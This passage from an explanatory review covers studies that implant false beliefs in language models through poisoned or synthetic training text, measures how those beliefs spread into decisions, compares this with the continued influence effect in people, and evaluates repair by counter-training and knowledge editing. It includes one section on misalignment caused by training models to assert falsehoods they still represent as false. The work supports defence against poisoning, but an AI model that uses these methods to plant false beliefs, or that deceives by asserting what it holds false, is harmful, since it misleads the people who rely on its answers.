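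Churina and colleagues saw a similar difference between languages in the models they trained on false English text. As training went on, the models gave fewer right answers in both English and Russian. In English they gave the planted answer more often, while in Russian more of their answers were neither the right one nor the planted one.

The format of a question can determine whether a false belief affects the answer. Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned models for the currency used in a country's capital. When they requested only the currency, one model correctly gave the euro for France and the peso for Chile. When they told it to name the capital first, it gave London and the pound for France, and Berlin and the euro for Chile. A model can give France's currency without using its capital, so the shorter format probably bypassed the false belief. Only four prompts, all from this model, met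 the researchers' strict conditions for a fair test. On the full set of 231 questions to three poisoned models, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when told to name the capital first and once in the short format. Asking a model to show its steps may therefore introduce a false belief into an answer that would otherwise have been right.

### When the number fades and the story stays

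A false claim about a capital contains only one error, but the Facebook posts about Australia's bushfires contained two. They gave an inflated number and referred to arson arrests when police had reported charges. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 passages from the posts, mixed into a much larger amount of ordinary text. They trained one comparison version on corrected posts and another on neutral text. They trained each version three times and gave every resulting model 12 prompts, such as requests for a summary or a public briefing.

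False claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the misled models' 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were answers to questions that didn't mention arson. Only seven gave the number of arrests as 183, and others gave it as 13, 18 or 133. A search for "183" would have missed more than half of the answers that repeated the false story. The count ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 across training runs, so 15 of 36 is a rough estimate.

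To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers wrote new passages that combined either number with either legal description. When the passages said "arrests for arson", models asserted arrests in 58.3% of answers if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% if they gave 183. Models trained on passages that described charges never asserted arrests, even when the passages gave 183. The arrest wording was therefore enough to teach the false story, whichever number accompanied it. One model trained on the arrest wording with the number 24 reported that "24 people" had been "arrested for arson". A check of the figure alone would count this answer as correct.

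The researchers also tested decisions that depended on the number. They asked the models how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, and compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, both above the true figure. The misled models gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training and 3 of 48 late in training, but wrong threshold decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds.

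Tian and Rizoiu conclude that the models lost the exact value but kept the gist that the number was large. The controls make this less certain. Wrong decisions also rose in the models trained on neutral text, from 55 to 68 of 96, and these models often answered 133 without having been trained on the posts. The false posts evidently made the decisions worse, since models trained on the corrected posts ended with 48 wrong decisions of 96, but some of the error comes from the model's tendency to guess high. No model in any group gave the right number at the end.

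### Neighbouring beliefs

If cakes baked at 450°F, other statements about kitchens and recipes would be more likely too. Probing experiments on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters measured how much training on a false claim changes a model's belief in such related statements. The experiments used three of the egregious claims from Slocum and colleagues, including the cake claim. For each claim, truth probes rated 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true. After training on the cake documents, the average rating of these statements in the smaller model rose from 0.48 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the larger model it stayed at about 0.46, even though the rating of the cake claim itself rose from 0.09 to 0.47. The larger model's belief in related statements clearly changed for only one of the three claims.

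This might suggest that larger models confine a false belief more tightly, but size is probably not the only factor. The 70-billion-parameter model that Slocum and colleagues trained used its false beliefs to answer questions about their consequences. A probe reading and a written answer may also disagree.

The same experiments found signs of more general confusion. In the larger model, the gap between the probe's ratings of plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 before training to between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. Some of the loss may therefore come from training on unfamiliar material, whether or not it is false.

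A false belief can also affect answers that have no logical connection to it. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), researchers taught a model that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago. The number 79 then appeared in its answers about how fast mammals run, how far they travel and how much DNA they have. Psychologists call this priming. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) tested it with 1,320 texts in three families of models, and found that the probability a model gave to a text's key word before training predicted how much the word would spread afterwards. A model taught a false claim about cakes that includes the number 450 might likewise write "450" where a recipe needs a different number. Testing only the logical consequences of the false claim would miss this error.

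A false belief may even affect how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on false versions of 12 facts. For each fact, they generated one dataset by instructing a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false, and another by describing a world in which the outcome was true. They removed the instructions from both datasets before training. Afterwards they asked unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment, such as a tendency to give harmful or deceptive answers.

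For 11 of the 12 facts, the coherent world produced less misalignment than the bare instruction. Among the models trained on instructed answers, misalignment was higher when a truth probe detected a stronger remaining belief in the true fact, with a correlation of 0.96. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from training a model to assert what it still represents as false. A correlation across 12 facts doesn't establish the cause, but if they are right, a correction could also cause misalignment when a model firmly holds the falsehood and learns only to recite the truth. They raise this risk for factual updates in general but did not test it on repairing an implanted belief.

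### Why results on downstream behaviour differ

Some implanted beliefs seem to have no effect on behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, used synthetic documents to implant claims about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on directly related questions but not on loosely related ones, and their behaviour on later tasks stayed the same. Training models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions, however, did affect their behaviour on a later task that measured gender bias.

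This seems to conflict with the smart-oven results, and with the document-trained models of Sutradhar and Roger, which reasoned from their false facts when making rough estimates and answering questions about causes. One likely reason is that some tasks depend on the claim more than others. Code to bake a cake has to set a temperature, but a model can often complete a task related to farming without using any particular fact about farms. Two people can also agree on how farms treat animals and still buy different food, so training on opinions may affect choices more directly than training on facts.

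The training material probably explains part of why the effect in Guess the Capital was small. The main Qwen experiments used five sentence templates, while Slocum and colleagues used varied synthetic documents that stated each claim's implications. They also found that such documents implanted beliefs better than plain explanatory text with the same number of tokens. The difference in training material can't explain the farming result, because that study also used synthetic documents.

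Competing true statements are another possible cause, since the main Qwen training included 465 true statements about each target country alongside the 1,000 false ones. But when Tian and Rizoiu removed the true statements in two further runs, switches from the true card to the false one exceeded the normal disagreement between controls by only 4.2 and 1.5 points.

Model size seems to matter within the Qwen2.5 family, where false choices rose by 14.4 points in the smallest model and 3.1 points in the 3-billion-parameter one. However, they rose by 10.3 points in the much larger Gemma model. The game is also hard for the smallest models, whose answers are unreliable even after truthful training. A false belief seems most likely to affect a decision when the task requires the fact as an intermediate step and training has taught the model what follows from it. This is still only a reasonable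 guess, because none of these studies varied the two conditions separately.

### The continued influence effect in people

People also keep using information they know was retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read that carelessly stored flammable materials had caused a warehouse fire, and later read a retraction. As *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* recounts, they acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the original cause when answering questions about the fire.

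Johnson and Seifert (1994) report in *Suppression of Misinformation in Memory* that readers who saw a false cause corrected still drew more inferences from it than readers who had never seen it, whether the correction came immediately or after several more facts about the event. Later studies have found much the same. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction usually reduces reliance on the falsehood, but often not to the level of people who never heard it. Those people correspond to the clean reference model in a test of restoration.

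People may keep relying on a false cause after it has been corrected because they recall the cause but not the correction. Another possibility is that they build a mental model of the event and would rather keep the false cause than leave a gap in the model. *The continued influence effect and situation models* reports evidence for an account of this second type, in which people fail to update the model properly. Corrections work better when they supply another cause to fill the gap. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a correction was more effective when it explicitly reminded people of the original claim, although repeating a falsehood was once thought risky because it makes the claim more familiar.

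Language models resemble people most in the results. A reader who remembers the retraction but still blames the flammable materials is like a model that names the right capital but picks the wrong card. In both cases, a falsehood also seems to have more influence when it is part of a coherent story. *Did he or didn't he?* notes that retracted claims about a person's character have influenced readers in some studies but not in others, possibly because such claims often don't fit the other information about the person. In *Knowingly Wrong*, coherent worlds produced deeper belief than bare assertions did.

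However, the causes may be very different in people and in models. Readers in these experiments usually see the false claim once or twice and can remember the claim and its retraction as separate events. The models in Guess the Capital learned from 1,000 statements per country, and further training on the truth would change their weights but might not leave any record that one claim had replaced another. Each question in the game also stands alone, so there is no story with a gap to fill. Remedies that work for people, such as offering another cause, are worth trying on models but need to be tested on them separately.

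The readers of the warehouse story held on to a conclusion that had lost its support. Models that receive a retraction during a conversation can make the opposite mistake and give up a conclusion that the remaining evidence still supports. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tested models by giving them a reason to choose one candidate and then withdrawing it. In one example, candidate B wins because of a priority rule. Without the rule, the highest score decides, and B still has the highest score, 95, but models often abandoned B anyway.

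## Training the model on the truth

The obvious remedy for a falsehood that a model learned from text is counter-training, which means training the model on text that states the truth. For the cake model, this involves writing documents in which cakes bake at 350°F.

### Building a corrective corpus

The document pipeline that implanted the cake belief can also run on a true description. A language model writes recipes, oven manuals and cookery lessons set in a world where cakes bake at 350°F. Some documents should state the temperature outright, while others should only use it, for instance in code that preheats an oven or in an estimate of a bakery's electricity bill. Slocum and colleagues found that clear statements made a model believe a claim and that variety led it to use the claim in related tasks, so a corrective corpus probably needs both. *Memorizing is Not Enough* (Xu, Ji and colleagues,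 2025) divides taught knowledge into four levels: memorization, retrieval, reasoning and association. It reports that different training methods suit different levels, so a corpus that only repeats the temperature may never teach the model to reason with it.

Deciding what to do about the false figure is harder. The models that Davidson and colleagues retrained gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one, probably because the training text never denied it, which is a reason to include denials. However, *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false can make the model believe the claim. A corpus full of sentences like "it is a myth that cakes bake at 450°F" might therefore strengthen the myth. A true statement that rules the figure out, such as "a cake at 450°F burns on the outside before the middle sets", may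 be safer, though this is only an inference from the two results.

The documents should also explain why the true figure is right. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that, to a model, a correction that contradicts what it has learned looks just like a false fact. In their experiments, coherent accounts usually caused less misalignment than bare assertions, which is an argument against simply training the model to repeat "350°F".

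Next, the developer mixes in ordinary text so that the model does not bring up oven temperatures in unrelated contexts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models trained on several of Slocum's false claims, including the one about cakes. Adding unrelated text made the models' activations less biased towards the trained subject, but it also affected how far the models adopted the claim. The equal mix that Slocum's team used is also a sensible starting ratio for a correction.

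The developer then trains the model to predict the mixed text, and trains a second copy for the same number of steps on ordinary text alone. The second copy is needed to tell whether the true statements changed the answer or any further training would have. If the developer also has a clean reference model, giving it the same correction reveals any damage that the corrective training does by itself.

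### Why leaving the falsehood out is not enough

The second copy is trained by replay, which is further training on ordinary text that omits the disputed claim. Models lose facts during later training, so the false ones might fade too. This would be a convenient repair, because nobody would have to write anything or even know the right answer.

Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make the words in the training text more likely. If the text never mentions how hot to bake a cake, no step compares the model's answer with the right one. The answer can still change as the model learns other things, but nothing in the text trains the model towards 350°F.

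Tian and Rizoiu tried replay on 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models that had learned false capitals. They trained the models for 2,048 updates on 120 statements about geography, none of which concerned the affected countries. The models began their answers with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts before replay and on 146 afterwards, and the number rose in all three runs. Because the replay statements were about geography, they may have made the models more likely to answer with a city name. After the same number of updates on the true capitals instead, the true capital was more probable than the false one in 163 of 165 comparisons, against 14 of 165 after replay.

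Longer replay did not help much either. In earlier experiments with one run each, a Qwen model and a SmolLM2 model received four times as much replay text as they had received in the poisoning stage. The Qwen model still gave the false capital in 13 of 24 direct answers, and the SmolLM2 model in 12 of 24.

The same held for two larger assistants, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. After training on fresh ordinary text, one still asserted the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences and the other in all 12. After the same amount of corrective training, both wrote 12 true sentences out of 12. Tian and Rizoiu then trained the corrected models on another 512,000 tokens that did not mention the affected countries, and neither model gave a false capital on any of its 48 factual questions. Other kinds of later training may still bring a false belief back.

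### The answer recovered and the decisions did not

Counter-training looks successful so far because the tests only required models to state the fact. Tian and Rizoiu also had the corrected models play Guess the Capital, in which a fixed rule uses a model's yes-or-no answers to choose one of eight cards.

In the harsher of their two experiments, false statements replaced every true statement about 11 countries in the training text. The false capitals formed a cycle, so each country received the capital of another country in the set. A matched clean model got the same training with the true capitals. Both models then went through 2,048 updates of either correction or replay, about 2.1 million tokens each. The researchers ran the experiment three times, with a different set of 11 countries each time.

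After correction, the poisoned models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but in the game they chose the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from random picking. Clean models that had received the same correction scored 88.4% in the game. An operator who checked only the direct comparisons would conclude that the poisoned models had been repaired.

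The poisoned models could still play the game before the correction, scoring between 81.1% and 93.5%, so they lost that ability during the training meant to repair them.

To separate the effect of the true statements from the effect of extra training, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta_{\text{corr}} = (C_P - R_P) - (C_A - R_A).$$

$C$ is the percentage of boards on which a model chose the right card after correction, and $R$ is the same percentage after replay. The subscript $P$ marks a model that began poisoned, and $A$ marks its clean counterpart. The first bracket is the effect of correction relative to replay on the poisoned model, and the second is the same effect on the clean model. A negative result means that correction had a worse effect on the poisoned model's accuracy than on the clean model's.

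The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points, an average of −55.7. It is easier to see where this comes from if the terms are regrouped so that poisoned and clean models stand side by side. After correction the average gap between them was 10.8 − 88.4 = −77.6 points. For the total to come to −55.7, the gap after replay must have been −21.9:

$$\Delta_{\text{corr}} = (10.8 - 88.4) - (-21.9) = -55.7.$$

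Every clean model stayed above 80% after replay, so the replayed poisoned models must have averaged more than 58%. Although replay left their false answers in place, they made far better decisions than the corrected models.

On 696 of 825 boards, a corrected model favoured the true capital in all five direct wordings but then chose a wrong card. The false capitals do not explain these errors, because the models chose the false capital's card on only 25 boards, when random picking would have done so on about 103. The yes-or-no answers behind these choices had become almost uninformative, with the models answering "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was right and to 49.0% of the others. On the questions that put the true and the false capital in the same group, accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models.

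This is general confusion, with little sign that the models were still reasoning from the false belief. A cake model in the same state would answer "350°F" and then write oven code with an arbitrary temperature. Tian and Rizoiu did not establish the mechanism. The cycle may have contributed, because each city was the false capital of one country and the true capital of another, and correction had to reassign all eleven at once.

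### When the truth was there all along

In the second, milder experiment, the researchers left true statements about each country in the training text and added the false ones beside them. Correction again restored the direct answer, and the models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, but this time game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. $\Delta_{\text{corr}}$ ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 points, so there was no consistent loss of accuracy specific to poisoned models. The positive values are not evidence of improvement, since several of the clean models had become worse at the game.

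Two measurements suggest that the false capitals were still easy to bring out after the correction. In the corrected poisoned models, the true capital's median log-probability lead over the false one was 4.5 to 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in clean models given the same correction. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital, the poisoned models chose its card on 125 of 165 boards and the clean ones on 72. Both groups scored nearly the same on the direct question, which measures only which capital is ahead.

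The contrast between the experiments fits the idea that a fact is easier to restore if training never stopped reinforcing it, but doesn't prove it, because the experiments also differed in how the false capitals were assigned and in how much false text the models saw. If the idea is right, a falsehood about a well-known subject should be easier to repair, since the web is full of true statements about it. The collapse to 10.8% would be more of a concern for an obscure subject on which nearly every document in the training data was wrong.

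### How far the result reaches

The evidence for the collapse comes from three runs of one small model with one kind of fact. Tian and Rizoiu had screened nine combinations for a much wider test, pairing three models with three kinds of fact (capitals, atomic numbers and American postal abbreviations). They dropped six before any poisoning because the clean models could not play the game well enough. Of the remaining three, only Qwen with capitals had clean models that stayed competent throughout.

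Correction restored the Llama model's factual preference, but all three of its clean versions fell below 80% in the game after the same training. In separate experiments, the researchers asked the Llama and Gemma assistants to make decisions by answering A or B. The corrected Llama gave no valid answer on any of 768 prompts. The corrected Gemma was right on 119 of 192 and answered A on 169. Models that had only ever seen true capitals failed in the same way, so poisoning can't explain the failures, and the corrective training damaged decisions even in models that had nothing to correct.

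All of these experiments corrected the models with short true statements. Training on varied documents that use the fact as well as state it might work better. Slocum's results make this plausible, because varied documents changed how a 70-billion-parameter model reasoned as well as what it recited. But those documents implanted falsehoods in a model that had no earlier falsehood to replace.

Effects measured in small models may also shrink in larger ones. *Beyond Endpoint Scores* (2026) compared two ways of giving a model a stream of factual updates. One rehearsed earlier updates, and the other used a hierarchy of small add-ons to the weights. Retention of earlier updates was 0.040 higher with the hierarchy in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but only 0.006 higher in one with 3 billion. The paper warns against assuming that an effect will be as large in a bigger model, and the same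 caution applies to a collapse observed at 1.5 billion parameters.

### How models settle conflicting claims

A model that undergoes counter-training has been trained on two conflicting answers to the same question. The amount and kind of corrective text it needs depend on how training resolves the conflict.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed every other influence by training models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would be misleading. If errors vary, a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text spreads its probability over many wrong solutions, and the correct one beats each of them without any real preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore added up all the errors that the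 problem generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_n}.$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct solution, and $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the probabilities it gives to the possible wrong ones. A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly one half. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8%, and the small shortfall came from differences in length between the solutions. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. (One consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, did lose ground to the truth, for reasons that remain unclear.)

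When the errors were consistent, the models' preference depended on how frequent those errors were. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which have already learned a great deal before they are trained on any particular falsehood. Prior knowledge does seem to help. When half of the text about a fact was false, the pretrained models in Churina and colleagues' study gave the planted false answer only about 30% of the time.

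Unlike scattered misprints in cookbooks, which partly cancel out, a planted story that always gives 450°F is consistent, so a corrective corpus has to outweigh it. The corrective documents should agree with one another for the same reason. If some gave 350°F, others 340°F and others 375°F, each figure would have less support.

The corrective text doesn't need to outnumber all the text the model was trained on before, because it comes last. One Gemma model trained 128 times on each false capital answered all 48 factual questions correctly after being trained 32 times on each true one. A reasonable first guess for correcting a whole story in a larger model is 2,000 to 10,000 documents, the number Slocum's team typically needed to implant a claim. At the prices they paid, generating 10,000 documents would cost about $20, so this is unlikely to be the main expense.

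How reliable a text looks also affects how strongly a model learns its claims. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies in different styles. They trained LLaMA2-7B on both and checked which version it assigned a higher probability. The newspaper-style version was more probable than the novel-style version in 63.9% of comparisons, and more probable than the social media version in 60.7%. Correctly spelled versions were more probable than misspelled ones in 59.5%. In a second family of models, larger models favored newspaper style over social media more strongly.

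Li and colleagues suspected that models favour these styles because text written in them usually agrees with other text. To test this, they attributed biographies to made-up newspapers and made one group of newspapers agree with most of the other biographies. The model then favoured that group even for people it had no other evidence about. When nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels, the original preference reversed, and the model favoured novels over newspapers.

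A developer should therefore write corrections in plain, well-spelled, formal prose. It might also help to attribute them to a source that appears elsewhere in the training text and is right about other things, though Li's experiments used people unfamiliar to the model and did not test this on an established belief. These advantages are small. The two versions in Li's main comparisons appeared equally often, so style acted mostly as a tie-breaker, and Slocum's team found that the reputation of the people quoted made little difference.

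Repetition can also weaken a model's preference for reliable sources when the conflicting claims are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) presented models with a table from a government registry and repeated copies of a conflicting table from a social media user. Telling Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition reduced the repeated claim's influence but did not restore their usual ranking of sources. A developer who has to choose should probably use many ordinary corrections rather than a few authoritative ones.

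### What else the model forgets

Any further training can weaken a model's other abilities, even if every sentence in it is true. Tian and Rizoiu measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters initially scored 77.4%. Training on true statements about Spain's capital lowered its score to 73.3%, and training on a false capital instead gave 73.0%. Documents about the position of the spleen lowered the score to about 69.5%, whether they were true or false. More than 90% of each loss therefore came from the training itself rather than from falsehood. Repeating the training on the true capital with other random seeds gave scores as low as 61.1%.

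The model may have forgotten less than these scores suggest. After the truthful training on Madrid, it chose option D for 40.6% of the questions, up from 24.2%, so part of the drop in its score came from favoring that letter. When each question followed five worked examples, the trained model scored 73.2% and the original 72.1%.

The Llama assistant failed more seriously. After truthful training, it answered all 768 decision prompts with a passage from the ordinary text in its training mix. That text came from only 80 documents, which were repeated many times during training. Ordinary text can protect a model's abilities only if there is enough of it. Fresh documents improved how well the Llama and Gemma models predicted unfamiliar text but did not help remove the false capitals.

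Ordinary web pages also contain little that resembles a conversation with an assistant. *InstructReplay* (2026) therefore mixes assistant replies into factual fine-tuning, aiming to preserve the model's general behaviour.

In a single trial on Gemma, Tian and Rizoiu tried to protect the model's decision-making by training it on 256 invented examples of decision tasks along with the true capitals. The model then answered 47 of 48 factual questions correctly and followed basic instructions perfectly. In another test, it had to give the right capital for every wording of the question and make the right decision however the options were labelled and ordered. It passed in 3 of 24 cases, compared with 7 of 24 for a model trained on the capitals alone.

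## Editing the fact in the model's weights

Counter-training adjusts many weights, and in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments it damaged abilities unrelated to the false fact. Knowledge editing is meant to avoid this by using an algorithm to calculate a change to only one or a few layers. Ideally, the cake model would then output "350°F", use that figure wherever the temperature matters, and otherwise stay the same.

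### Finding where the model recalls a fact

Most editing methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The cake model's false fact has the subject "cake", the relation "bakes at" and the object "450°F", and the edit should replace the object with "350°F". This requires finding where the network retrieves the object.

In each layer of a language model, attention copies information from earlier words to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each word separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find out which parts of the model matter for recalling facts. They gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and recorded its activations. They then added random noise to the subject's name, which usually made the model lose the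 answer. They repeated the noisy run with one recorded activation restored, at one layer and one word, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward networks contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

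### The ROME update

The feed-forward network in each layer contains two weight matrices. The first turns the activations at a word into a list of numbers $k$, and the second, $W$, turns $k$ into the network's output, $Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a key-value store. The key $k$ identifies a fact's subject, and the value $v = Wk$ encodes what the model recalls about that subject. Their algorithm, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes $W$ in one middle layer so that the subject's key produces a new value.

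To calculate the key, $k_*$, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and averages the numbers that reach $W$ at the last token. To find the new value, $v_*$, it searches for an output at that token that makes the model predict the new object. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "cake is a" close to what it was, so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model takes a cake to be. ROME then calculates the new matrix:

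$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

$W$ is the original matrix and $\hat{W}$ is the edited one. $C$ equals $KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from other text, so it describes which directions those keys usually point in. The researchers estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia. $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$, and $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The numerator is the difference between the value the edit should produce and the value $W$ produces now. The denominator is a single number that sets the scale. The term added to $W$ is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one.

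Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. This change is large only if $k$ overlaps with $k_*$, and $C^{-1}$ reduces the overlap along directions that many other keys share. So the new temperature should hardly affect what the model says about car engines, but the key for "biscuit" may be similar enough to $k_*$ that its output partly changes too.

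### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the main difference: ROME requires the new value to come out exactly, while MEMIT accepts a small error on each fact, which lets it solve for a whole batch at once. It adds

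$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

to the weight matrix. $K_1$ has one column for the key of each edited fact, and $R$ holds the matching gaps between the new values and the current ones. $C_0$ is a scaled version of ROME's $C$, and the scale sets how strongly the update protects old facts against new ones. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions, compared with 21.0% when the team applied ROME over and over.

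Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, wanted firmer protection for everything else. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and looked for directions that these keys hardly use. A projection matrix $P$ strips any change down to those directions. A projected change $\Delta P$ then satisfies $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, so

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

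and the outputs for the 100,000 facts stay as they were. The complete update is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1},$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also protects, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small. $P$ replaces the term $C_0$ in MEMIT's formula.

The protection is less complete in practice than in the equation. Real keys use every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues had to treat directions used less than a set threshold as unused. A fact outside the Wikipedia sample may also have a key that the projection doesn't cover. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% after MEMIT. But its score on neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5%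 to 67.9%.

### Where editing stands now

Researchers now use ROME and MEMIT mainly as baselines and objects of study. AlphaEdit is more reliable, though not in every respect. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same success rates as the original study on the same models. They could not reproduce its score for how well longer generated text agrees with the edits, getting 3.4 on Llama 3 instead of 32.4. Results were less consistent on newer models.

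Most success rates in this field come from lenient tests. A common one counts an edit as successful if the new answer has become more probable than the old one. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let the edited models write their answers freely and had another language model judge them. After a long series of AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters correctly answered 69.5% of the edited questions, 55.5% of the paraphrases and 8.6% of the questions that depended on an edited fact. ROME's scores fell to nearly zero over the same series. Every method that changed the weights did worse than a simple system that looked up the new fact when a question came in.

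Some recent methods don't write individual facts into the weights. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), for example, trains a model once in the general skill of reasoning from updated facts.

### Test sets without a wrong belief to correct

The usual test sets also don't reproduce the task of correcting a model's false beliefs. CounterFact, the standard collection for ROME and its successors, replaces true facts with false ones. Other collections supply correct facts, but their makers didn't check that the model had been wrong. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters correctly answered between 37% and 61% of the questions in three common test sets before any editing. A score of 97% after editing is therefore weak evidence of how many errors the edits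 corrected.

To build a better test, the team asked three models questions on 26 topics and sampled about 2,000 that each model got wrong. One fine-tuning method had scored almost 100% on the usual test sets, but it corrected only about 60% of these errors in two of the three models. MEMIT's score dropped by a similar amount.

Even this test is probably easier than repairing an implanted belief. Many of the wrong answers must have been guesses or out-of-date facts, such as the name of OpenAI's former chief scientist. A guess should be easier to overwrite because little training supports it, whereas the cake model learned the false temperature from 40,000 documents that agreed with one another.

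### Failure to reach related facts

An edit to one fact should also change whatever follows from it. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that associates the athlete Mark Trumbo with basketball, until an edit changes the sport to football. The model's answer to which country Trumbo's sport comes from should then change from the United States to the country it associates with football. Edited models often fail to make this step from the new sport to its country.

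Huang and colleagues measured the problem on the errors they had collected and found that most edited models did worse than before the edit on questions that needed two to six steps. The unedited models answered some correctly despite getting the first step wrong, probably because they had memorised the final answers. The edits apparently disturbed some of those memorised answers without giving the models a new fact to reason from.

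One reason may be that ROME stores the new value under a key calculated from the end of the subject's name. A recipe that mentions "cake" just before the temperature may produce a similar key, but a line of smart-oven code may not. A question that starts from the object, such as what bakes at 350°F, doesn't produce the subject's key. This may also help explain why the claims Slocum's team implanted with AlphaEdit rarely affected related tasks.

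Yang and colleagues studied how models answer two-step questions. A question about the country where Trumbo's sport originated names Trumbo but not the sport, so the model has to recall the sport internally. Neurons associated with the sport then activate other neurons, often in later layers, that hold information about that country. Methods designed for one-step questions miss part of this pathway. ACE edits both groups of neurons. Compared with an earlier method, PMET, it improved accuracy on multi-step questions by 37.46% on Qwen3-8B but only 9.44% on the older GPT-J.

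### The old fact under the edit

An edit could also fail to spread because the old fact is still in the model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this by trying to undo edits without knowing what each edit had changed. They used ROME and MEMIT to edit thousands of facts from the CounterFact dataset, replacing, for example, "radium" with "krypton" as the element that Marie Curie discovered. They then trained a single mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some weights in an edited layer and sets the rest to zero. They trained it to make the original answer more probable than the planted one, with penalties for removing many weights or changing the model's other predictions.

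If every edit worked in its own way, a mask trained on some edits would have no effect on others. The team therefore applied the mask to edits that were not in its training set.

| Method | Model | Weights removed from the edited layer | Unseen edits reversed | Top answer same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
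| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

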